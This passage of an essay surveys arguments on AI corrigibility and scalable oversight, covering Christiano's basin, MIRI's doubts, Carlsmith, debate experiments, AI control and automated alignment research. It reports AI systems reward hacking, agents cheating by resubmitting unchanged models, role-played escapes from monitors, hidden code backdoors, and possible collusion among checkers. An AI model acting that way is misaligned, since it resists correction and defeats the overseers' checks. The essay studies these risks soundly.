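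This is a good argument for how a machine's misunderstandings could shrink, provided it is already trying to do what its overseers want. Christiano does not extend the argument to wrong goals. He writes that if a machine cares about long-term outcomes and accepts correction only as a means to them, a slight difference in values makes it and its overseer adversaries.

He also grants that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly make it lose its corrigibility, so developers have to build machines whose likely successors are ones in which small faults still tend to shrink. And if a machine learns its corrigibility from training, this can't protect it against failures of the learning itself, such as odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations. To address those failures, he looked to other methods, mainly adversarial training, in which developers search for cases that make the system fail and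 train it on them.

### Obedience as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, draws a stricter conclusion from Christiano's basin. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training a machine whose overriding aim is to keep a designated person able to understand, direct and correct it. The machine would protect itself only as a tool belonging to that person, and would stop doing so if ordered to shut down. They suggest that it would also try to get better at empowering its overseer, which would draw it further into the basin.

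Potham and Harms's examples show how narrow the aim is. A machine that finds the refrigerator door open closes it, because the overseer can reopen a door but can't restore spoiled food. It then tells the overseer. A machine told to throw away everything in the pantry fails the test if it gives the good tins to a food bank, because it is then pursuing something other than keeping its overseer in control. A machine would also fail if it refused an order to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Potham and Harms therefore want certified overseers and technical limits on some harmful acts, even when the overseer orders them.

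Harms thinks that any second goal would undermine a machine's willingness to accept correction. If a machine must both cure cancer and accept correction, the goal of curing cancer gives it a reason to weaken the correction. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, he expects any grander preference about the world, even one that people share, to become distorted as machines improve themselves, until it leads to an attempt to seize power. In terms of the model, he puts r above 1 for goals about the world and hopes that it is below 1 for the wish to be correctable. *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal* (2024) similarly argues that AI companies are on course to give their systems goals that conflict with corrigibility.

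Potham and Harms plan to train models of increasing size, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and test whether the disposition survives further training. That would come close to measuring r. They report no results, and Harms said in the interview that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. He called the approach "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow down AI development.

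Harms has since revised parts of the case, though he still thinks corrigibility is the least bad target. He had offered a formula as a first attempt to state the goal mathematically. It measured a person's power as what their choices achieve minus a baseline. He later saw that the baseline described the ordinary case, in which people act on the values they really hold, and that a machine could score well by making that case dreadful. A machine that maximised the formula would therefore have had a reason to ruin the world. Harms wrote that none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed, and he abandoned the formula except as a cautionary tale. The mistake shows how easily a small error in stating a goal can reverse its meaning, but it doesn't refute the basin idea.

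His second revision concerns the basin itself. A small change to a neural network need not produce a small change in how corrigible it is, so small adjustments may not turn a nearly corrigible machine into a perfectly corrigible one, even though people imagine the two as lying close together. The better machine might need a different design altogether, and a change that large could take the developers out of the basin they were trying to descend.

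The third revision, about feedback, seems the most serious. Harms now expects that, without a much better theory of how minds work, developers will stop seeing faults long before the machine is reliably corrigible. He compares them to someone who repairs an engine until it stops making a grinding noise, though the cause may still be there. A test drive would show whether an ordinary engine is fixed, but a failed test of a very powerful machine could be irreversible.

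A version of the model with two kinds of fault illustrates this. Visible faults start at 0.10 and halve with each generation, hidden faults start at 0.01 and grow by 10% with each generation, and no new faults appear. The total falls from 0.11 to about 0.02 in five generations, which would reasonably encourage developers. It then rises again and passes 1 in the forty-ninth generation.

### Why MIRI thinks deference is unnatural

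Harms's colleagues at MIRI mostly doubt that the basin exists for very capable machines. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because hard problems and long projects both reward getting around obstacles, and the thinking that gets past a technical difficulty also gets past an overseer's rule. Developers can try to make the machine stop being resourceful whenever its overseers are the obstacle, but MIRI expects this exception to be fragile because it runs against everything else that training rewards.

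Training may not instil the exception properly. It might instead produce a habit that looks like deference in every test but differs from it slightly. As the machine becomes more capable, the habit leads to behaviour that differs more and more from what real deference would produce.

Reflection makes faults in obedience worse, because a machine that could read and rewrite its own design would use its current goals to judge the part that lets people change them. MIRI's online material compares the machine to a person who refuses a pill that would make them enjoy murder, even though they would be content after taking it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints several of MIRI's texts, adds that even a machine whose preferences change over time would want them to develop in its own way, just as people would not want someone to replace their way of weighing moral arguments.

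MIRI is concerned with wrong goals, which, unlike misunderstandings, the machine has a reason to keep. This makes r depend also on how much correction the machine can block. If faults would grow by 10 per cent each generation without correction and the overseers remove 30 per cent of them, r is 0.77. Once the machine can block three-quarters of those corrections, r is slightly above 1. An r measured in weaker machines could therefore be accurate for them and still be a poor guide to stronger ones.

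MIRI makes the same point with the example of Bob, a man somebody wants to make dictator of a country. Trying him out first as mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still remove him. Developers can likewise study a machine only while it is too weak to take over, and have to infer how it would behave once it could.

Much of MIRI's confidence comes from its failed attempts at the shutdown problem. It held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a good design. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* treats this as a sign that deference does not fit the deep structure of planning. It also admits that people have put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. The failure is some evidence, but only about the kind of machine the mathematicians were studying.

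That machine picks whatever gives the highest expected value of a single score, like the perfectly consistent chooser in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory. One reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* called this theory a dead end. The reader argued that evolution has been optimising animals for a very long time, yet they are nothing like such choosers, partly because thinking uses energy. Another reader answered that the theory is still the best available, and that nobody throws out Newton's predictions because his theory of gravity has gaps. A third replied that Newton's theory is accurate in nearly all everyday cases, whereas people and language models depart from the ideal all the time, for example by following rules.

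The critics seem right about present systems and about people. MIRI's argument concerns machines far more capable than either, which might become more consistent as they improve. Christiano disputes that step as well. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine might look corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano answered that deference could be part of how the machine reasons, including how it reconsiders things, rather than a principle it looks up and reconsiders. Nobody has shown that training can produce this kind of deference.

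### A limited machine with many safeguards

If nobody knows whether r is below 1, developers could limit the machine and keep the number of generations small. Yudkowsky once invited readers to list safeguards for a deliberately limited AI that a world might build in an emergency. The challenge came from a story of his that has a passage close to Christiano's basin. In that passage, the first version need not be perfect, as long as its self-correction ends "in exactly the right final place".

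*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* expands one of the answers, by the researcher Jan Kulveit, and warns that it may not represent his views accurately. Several of his safeguards remove reasons for a machine to extend itself. It could care very little about distant rewards, incur a growing penalty for each additional step of reasoning, or want to stop existing once the task is done. It could also have a goal it can satisfy completely, such as making 100 paperclips. Other safeguards catch faults from outside. Small, fast watchdog programs react to unusual behaviour, and separate models predict whether people would approve of a plan.

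Kulveit wrote the list using Yudkowsky's framing of the problem, which Kulveit would not normally use. The summary describes some gaps. For example, a machine that wants exactly 100 paperclips may still do something drastic to be as sure as possible of getting them. The list is more useful for avoiding premise 2 than for answering it, because a machine that does one job and stops has no long series of successors in which faults could grow. The list is little use to an owner who wants a superintelligence to keep running.

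### Do the machine's motives have to be exactly right?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Yudkowsky and Soares in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He agrees that training will probably leave AI systems with somewhat alien motives, and that a superintelligence pushing as hard as it could towards a slightly wrong picture of the ideal future would produce a result nearly worthless by human standards. But he thinks they assume too readily that a machine's motives have to be exactly right.

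That standard applies to a machine that people trust to shape the future without further correction. Carlsmith wants a machine that follows instructions safely, and the motives that matter for this are those that make it reject options such as deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown. These motives apply to actions rather than to distant outcomes. An honest person may refuse to lie today even if the refusal will lead to five lies later. Similarly, the machine would follow its instructions now even if that meant being shut down and following none tomorrow.

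Carlsmith thinks such motives tolerate more error. He imagines a machine that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the machine's training but differs from it in some odd cases. The difference would be dangerous only if the machine actually met such a case and the result was disastrous. He compares this with recognising pictures of cats. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but they still label most new pictures correctly. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a far more exact concept, because the search for that image would exploit any flaw in the concept.

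Carlsmith also objects to a step in the book's argument about ambition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine with many strange drives to have at least one that more resources would always help satisfy. Carlsmith replies that one such drive does not determine what the machine does overall. Its aversion to certain acts and to the consequences of a failed takeover could outweigh the drive, unless taking over is so easy that it has almost no downside.

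His reply weakens the claim that any fault is fatal, but it doesn't show that faults shrink. A tolerance for error sets how large e can safely become, while premise 2 is about whether e keeps growing. If r is above 1, e will eventually exceed even a wide tolerance.

The tolerance also depends on how hard the machine searches, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A machine with a goal that a forbidden act would serve will look for the nearest act that the prohibition doesn't cover. If its aversion wrongly lets through one harmful plan in 10,000, a machine that considers ten harmful plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one that passes, while a machine that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one. The aversion is equally accurate in both machines, so the same fault can become more dangerous as machines become more capable.

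Carlsmith adds that if the aversion is too weak, a large enough prize overrides it, and if it is too strong, the machine becomes too cautious to be useful. A machine that comes to understand the world in new terms may also find that its old concept of lying no longer applies to anything. He takes seriously the idea that advanced minds may simply tend towards autonomy. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate capability, whose options people can still restrict, and he wants to use their work to make later systems safe. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines to refuse power when their drives are alien, though less hopeless than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

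### Obedient to whom?

In Christiano's basin, a machine moves towards what its overseer wants, which assumes that the overseer's wishes stay fixed. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, gives the example of an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums before writing his will. The valet can sway him just by choosing which pictures go on top. If the billionaire is becoming senile, he may want help to decide as he would have in his prime, but his memory of his younger self is badly flawed. The valet could serve the billionaire as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was, and might choose the wrong version even if he obeys it perfectly.

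The problem is harder if the billionaire wants to give to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. Whatever the valet teaches him will shape his values. Armstrong concludes that a powerful machine can't be fully corrigible until somebody has worked out what people really value, and that corrigibility adds little at that point. He allows that moderate versions could be useful before then.

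In a comment on the post, Christiano proposed asking the machine what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits it wants to change the overseer's mind, the overseer can tell it to stop. If it hides this, it will need more and more elaborate lies to keep its answers consistent, so there should be a clear difference between a corrigible machine and a deceitful one. Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too. The valet could honestly say he was helping his employer write the best will he could.

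Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a case that involves no deceit. A machine honestly offers to discuss a moral question, but it gives some kinds of argument slightly too much weight. Its user asks sensible questions, gets truthful replies and ends up persuaded of something false. If the machine is supposed to serve the user as he was before the conversation, nothing pulls it back towards his old view. If it serves the user as he is now, there is a basin, but the machine can move it by changing his views. Dai worried that small errors of this kind could compound.

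The model can show both the correction of the machine and the machine's influence on its user. In one example, the two start a distance of 1 apart. In each generation, correction moves the machine half of the remaining distance towards the user, while their conversations move the user a tenth of it towards the machine. The distance soon vanishes, but the user has moved about a sixth of the way to the machine's original mistake. If each generation also adds a new error of 0.01 in the same direction, the distance settles at about 0.017 and the machine does well on every test of obedience. But the user keeps drifting, and has moved a full unit after about 500 generations.

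Christiano accepted that the basin has to follow the current user and that it can move. He aimed for a machine that helps people in the way they want to be helped, which does not guarantee that they reach the right moral answers. He considered this drift a much smaller concern than failures of corrigibility. He also thought it plausible that social changes of recent centuries, such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties, had changed people's values without their endorsement more than AI would. Dai expected machines to eventually mediate nearly all human conversation, which no earlier technology has done. Christiano's answer holds up on obedience, because the machine still does what its user says, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants correction to bring the machine back to what people originally wanted.

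### Selection among machines

So far r has described a single line of machines that its developers are trying to improve. When many machines are in use, some kinds also spread faster than others, which could favour disobedience even if no machine has disobedience as a goal. Proponents of an argument called substrate-needs convergence take this idea furthest. They argue that if machinery could maintain and reproduce itself without human help, the components whose effects on the world happened to keep them running would persist and multiply, whatever goals their designers gave them. Given enough time, they say, this would remake the planet to suit machines, which tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do.

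The basic mechanism is sound, and its speed depends on the size of the advantage. If one machine in a thousand ignores some rule, and ignoring it lets a machine spread 2 per cent faster per generation, the rule-breakers need about 350 generations to become half of the population. With a 20 per cent advantage, they need 38.

If inspectors find and remove just over 2 per cent of the rule-breakers in each generation, the smaller advantage disappears and the rule-breakers dwindle. Software, unlike living things, can also be copied exactly, so developers could keep the supply of new variants low. As long as people decide which machines to build, selection favours the machines that people choose. The proponents accept this for aeroplanes, so their argument depends on machines that no longer need people to build them.

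They reply that no control system could track more than a tiny part of such machinery's effects. They do not prove that the untracked effects must be fatal, and their claim of near-certain extinction goes well beyond what the mechanism supports. But inspection has a weakness that resembles Harms's quiet engine. It removes the rule-breakers that inspectors can recognise and leaves the others to multiply, so the faults that survive many rounds of inspection will tend to be ones inspectors cannot see.

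## Whether machines can help people oversee stronger machines

Premise 3, about the slower and less capable overseer, describes people working alone. People could miss fewer faults by using AI systems they already trust to read the machine's plans, test its code and watch its behaviour at its own speed. Researchers call such methods *scalable oversight* because the help can in principle improve along with the machines.

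### Checking and producing

A weaker system can help in this way only if checking a piece of work takes less ability than producing it, as is often the case. No existing computer can split a well-chosen 600-digit number into its two prime factors, but a phone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors together. The proof-checkers described earlier have the same advantage.

Checking a claim is harder when the claim is that something will never happen. Anyone can confirm that a program sorts a given list by running it, but a checker who wants to confirm that the program has no hidden flaw must rule out every input on which it might misbehave. Much of what an overseer wants to know about a superintelligence is what it will never do. A weaker checker can therefore probably handle some gap in ability, but not an arbitrarily large one, and most plans for scalable oversight divide the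 gap into steps.

### A chain of overseers

In the usual plan, people oversee a system slightly more capable than they are. Once they have good reason to trust it, they have it oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. No overseer has to supervise a machine far more capable than itself, but every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9, independently, all ten succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For all ten to succeed nine times in ten, each would have to succeed about 99 times in 100.

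Smaller steps should make each link more reliable, but they also mean more links. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out which effect wins. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who is the overseer, and a Houdini, a usually stronger system that tries to get past the Guard. They rated both on the Elo scale from chess, on which

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

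where G and H are the two ratings. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

For each game, they gave every AI model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They compared these ratings with the model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once better play is impossible. A simple counting game, in which the first player to say "21" wins, roughly fitted this pattern.

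They then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify which other player is secretly killing them. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates events and decides whether the AI escapes.

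More capable models made better overseers in all four games, though only slightly better in Backdoor Code. Their opponents' improvement varied more. Debaters and would-be escapers hardly improved with general capability, and the Mafia player improved more slowly than the villagers. The opponents gained more than the overseers only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models produced working flaws more often, but those flaws were no harder to spot than weaker models' working flaws.

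Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the final machine is 400 points above the first overseer and the chain has the best number of links. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames, and they were lower for stronger machines. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

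These odds are poor, but they come from games. The models were only following a prompt to misbehave, and nothing actually escaped when a monitor lost a role-play about an escape. A real overseer might also get many chances to notice the same fault. However, the calculation assumes that the links are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real errors might compound from one link to the next. If people had to repeat the whole exercise regularly, the risk would also accumulate, as a constant yearly risk does.

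An example shows why there is a best number of steps. Suppose the final machine is 800 points above the first overseer, each side's skill rises at the same rate as its general capability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal capability.

| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that they all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
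| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 6 | 82% | 31% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Dividing the gap into steps helps a great deal at first. But even a step between equals would fail one time in eleven, so beyond four steps the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit of making each step smaller. Engels and colleagues prove that when an overseer has no advantage over an equally capable machine, a single step works better than any chain of intermediate overseers. In their own games, the best number of steps grew with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but in Backdoor Code it rose to two and then fell to one.

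A chain can therefore only extend the overseer's existing advantage across a larger gap, so designers need forms of oversight that favour the overseer to begin with.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is the most studied candidate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support, since its models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed. Early experiments on whether debate helps the judge gave mixed results, and newer ones have begun to show when it helps.

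In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems with known answers. The stronger model proposed a solution and also played a critic, who could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. For the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky et al. note that five pairs is a small sample.

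A judge's errors matter more when a machine is learning from its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its answers to set its rewards. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the experimenters rewarded the model for correct answers instead of relying on the judge.

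The critic thus recovered about 45 per cent of a gap of less than five points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result because people without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge by being long-winded, and it won almost every debate until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its criticisms. They think this probably happens by default. The limit was 150 words, which is too short to explain some errors.

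Experiments with human judges gave somewhat different results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but questioning a single adviser who argued for one answer didn't raise it. Each question had two possible answers, so debate took people from below the 50 per cent expected from guessing to slightly above it. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more heavily, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

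Weaker AI judges benefited from the debates much less reliably than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that may be due to chance. The AI judges had less room to improve, but the result still raises doubts about the chain, because people judge only at the first link and machines must judge at all the others.

Some judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, but stronger ones did 2.8 and 3.7 per cent worse. The best method may therefore differ from one link in the chain of oversight to the next.

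A weaker system can also teach a stronger one instead of judging it. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, developers train a strong model on a weak model's imperfect examples and hope that it learns the intended task rather than the weak model's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) tried this on interactive tasks and included the weak model's failed attempts in the training data. The strong models consistently outperformed their teachers, and reached up to 39.4 per cent of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. Perhaps they already had most of the ability and only needed some indication of what people wanted. That would be encouraging if obedience works the same way, but the experiment measured success at tasks, and a strong model can outperform its teacher without becoming easier to correct.

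### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic about the chain. In a 2023 essay arguing that AI is easy to control, they pointed out that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do to a child or a pet. If a network contained a secret plan to kill people, they expected training to take apart the circuits behind it and reuse them to improve performance. They also expected machines to learn human values easily, since children pick them up within a few years. They argued that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, and that this seemed able to continue without limit.

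Critics reply that developers can read the numbers but mostly don't know what they mean. Training also selects for good performance, and a capable machine with the wrong goals would also perform well if it understood that it needed a high score. It could know exactly what people value without caring about it. Critics expect machines below human level to be fairly easy to control, so they don't consider success with those machines much evidence about superintelligence. At some point in the chain, a system whose work people can check has to oversee one whose work they can't.

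DeepMind's experiment partly supports each side. Developers had full access to the numbers inside the model, yet training still taught it to satisfy the judge rather than do the mathematics correctly. Adding a critic reduced this problem, at least on questions where the critic could find the mistakes.

The optimists also have a fallback position that concedes a good deal to the pencil argument. Belrose and Pope allowed that future AI might be less controllable in a strict sense, for instance because it thinks too fast for people to supervise directly. But they argued that people could still instil their values in it, so that it would be aligned even if people didn't control it.

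### Safety that doesn't rest on trust

A more cautious line of research, called AI control, assumes that alignment may have failed. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that AI companies should ensure that their safety measures prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the models are misaligned and deliberately try to defeat those measures. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* explains that alignment research tries to make harmful goals less likely, while control research tries to keep people safe from a machine that has such goals.

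Advocates of this claim acknowledge that it has a limit. Redwood Research says that, for "early transformatively useful AIs", companies could meet its standard without a fundamental breakthrough. That presumably means the first systems able to greatly change research and the economy, not machines vastly more capable than people. For more advanced systems, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* identifies superhuman strategies as the central challenge, since people can't block a route to power that they would never have thought of.

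MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a similar 2023 statement about supervision in general. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, said that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" and that new breakthroughs are needed.

The control position is therefore compatible with much of the pencil argument. Its advocates need the arrangement to last only until better-founded alignment methods exist, and a small yearly risk may be tolerable for a few years. The danger is that nobody finds those methods in that time. One way to find them sooner is to have the supervised machines work on alignment.

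### Machines as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), tested a modest version of this idea. Teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and the exploitation of flawed scoring. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. For all ten failures, the leading method improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

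For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best machine-made method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, which favours methods that scored well by luck. The 28 humans may not have represented the strongest researchers either.

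A smaller experiment in the study is closer to a link in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the index that Chen and colleagues used.

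People already knew how to measure all ten failures, so the agents always had a score to improve. The agents reduced the visible faults described in the earlier model, but nobody knows what happened to the hidden ones. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

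The agents also cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601 trials, or 2.4 per cent, most of them attempts to resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these became a reported result. But these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the monitor might miss agents that tried harder.

### Robust compliance

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem in time. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he argues that by the time a superhuman AI safety researcher exists, companies and governments will already rely on AI where it could do great harm. He also expects safety to need many layers of defence, as computer security does, rather than one brilliant insight. Finding a software flaw faster, for example, is little use without a system for delivering the fix. He would therefore always devote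 a fixed, fairly large share of computing power to safety.

Barak wants machines to follow a written specification exactly where it is clear and to interpret it elsewhere as a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. They should keep to it even when someone gives them hostile input. This is closer to control than to alignment, because people write the rules and decide when to change them. Barak accepts the drawback that such a machine would not overrule its chain of command the way Stanislav Petrov did. Petrov, a Soviet officer, helped to avert a possible nuclear war in 1983 by treating a missile warning as a false alarm, against protocol.

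One reader replied that machines ought to care about people too, since people can't always put what they want into words. "Make me money" is easier to specify than "make my life meaningful". Barak agreed that he wants machines to care, but he wants them to defer first and rely on that care only where the instructions leave a gap.

He admits that nobody yet knows how to achieve compliance this reliable. The standard must be very high because machines act so often. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each made one decision an hour, the same rate would still produce a failure about every three weeks, though most would presumably be minor.

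Barak doesn't think one failure has to be fatal, even if it produces an unaligned superintelligence. In his view, the damage such a machine can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present arsenal, North Korea might have ruled the world two centuries ago, but today other countries contain it. Likewise, aligned machines could contain unaligned ones as long as the aligned machines had far more resources.

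Another reader objected that AI might produce a century's worth of dangerous technology in five years, and that the defenders would have to cope with all of it. If there were ten such technologies and the defenders had a 95 per cent chance against each, they would survive all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Barak answered that attackers don't have an unlimited advantage, and that he is assuming the aligned side has overwhelming superiority. That reply seems reasonable if the aligned machines really are aligned, but people again need reliable oversight to know that they are.

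### Checkers with the same faults

Using several checkers helps much more if they make different mistakes. Three independent checkers that each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only one fault in a thousand. If they tend to make the same mistakes, all three may miss the same 10 per cent, and the second and third add nothing. AI systems often share training data and methods, and copies of one model are identical, so their mistakes may overlap.

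*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this to a chain in which each generation of machines does research to help assess whether the next is safe. The paper sets aside deliberate sabotage and argues that honest machines could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken verdict. Suppose ten papers all conclude that the next machine is safe, but all rely on the same unproven theory of how such machines behave. A reader starts at even odds that the machine is safe and thinks each paper doubles those odds. If the papers were independent, the reader would put the chance of danger at about one in 1,000. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the chance is one in three.

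Human review may not remove the shared errors, because training on human approval, like repeated inspection, tends to leave the errors that people don't notice. Machines may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that uses a file name that gives away the purpose of a test to the model taking it.

The obvious remedy is to use different kinds of checker, and some evidence supports it. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar AI judges, outnumbered members were more likely to give up their answer when it was right than when it was wrong. In mixed panels, they were more likely to give it up when it was wrong. But if only a few companies can build checkers strong enough for the upper links, and they all train them in much the same way, those checkers may not differ much.

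Checkers could also side with the machine they are supposed to check. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their version of debate assumes the debaters really oppose each other, and that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. AI agents can work together without permission, as hundreds of them did in an attack in July 2026. A checker could side with another machine without feeling any loyalty to it. If both have the same wrong goal, reporting the other machine would work against that goal.

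### Where nobody can judge the result

Scalable oversight usually breaks a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this works for deciding whether a new machine is safe. Some of the smaller questions still call for judgement, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one, and experts disagree about the answers. Somebody then has to combine the answers, allowing for what they have in common, and existing methods don't cover this step.

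Scientists have often recovered from poor judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after later experiments and theory. Researchers can't safely wait for the same kind of correction here, because the decisive experiment would be to release the machine and see what it does.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can answer and novices can't. Researchers could give novices different kinds of machine help and have the experts mark the results. This would show which methods let people judge work somewhat beyond them. Nobody could mark the answers when the work is beyond the experts too, so researchers would have to assume that the same methods still hold.

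## What other relations between unequals show

Nobody has overseen a superintelligence yet, so people on both sides also argue from older relations in which one party was far more capable than the other. These comparisons are weak evidence, partly because each side picks the ones that suit it. They are more useful for showing what a lasting arrangement seems to need.

### Gorillas, sparrows and a tiger cub

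Stuart Russell wrote in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the gorillas would probably wish by now that they hadn't. Hardly anyone wishes gorillas harm, but people decide how much forest gorillas keep because people, though much weaker, think and organise better.

The comparison supports premise 5, that a loss of control would be permanent, since gorillas cannot reverse their position. It has no bearing on premise 2, about small departures that grow, because humans never obeyed gorillas. The outcome is also not always bad for the weaker side. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand because people chose to protect them. Russell thought safe machines were feasible, though not easy, and proposed making them uncertain about human values, the idea behind the off-switch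 game.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to help with their nests. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls first. The others think that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind to study taming soon find it difficult without an owl to practise on, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. A fable isn't evidence, and the owl has a motive to harm sparrows that a machine might lack, since owls eat them. But people would face the same difficulty whatever the machine's motives, because they can't practise controlling a superintelligence before they have one.

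Geoffrey Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub, which is cute while it is small. In April 2025 he told CBS News that anyone raising one has reason to worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them as an adult (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The cub's owner is safe at first only because the cub is weak, and can lose control as it grows even if its behaviour doesn't get worse beforehand. This supports MIRI's warning that tests on a weak machine may reveal little about a strong one.

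Zoos, however, keep grown tigers for decades. A tiger is stronger than its keepers but less intelligent, so they can build an enclosure that it never learns to open. This suggests that people can control something stronger than they are, but the keepers rely on being more intelligent, an advantage people would not have over a far more intelligent machine.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

In medieval Egypt, soldiers who had trained from boyhood to obey overthrew their masters. They were called *mamluks*, from the Arabic for "owned". From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers bought boys from the Turkish-speaking steppe, converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and usually freed them afterwards. The boys had no local families or allies, so rulers expected them to be loyal only to the man who had bought them.

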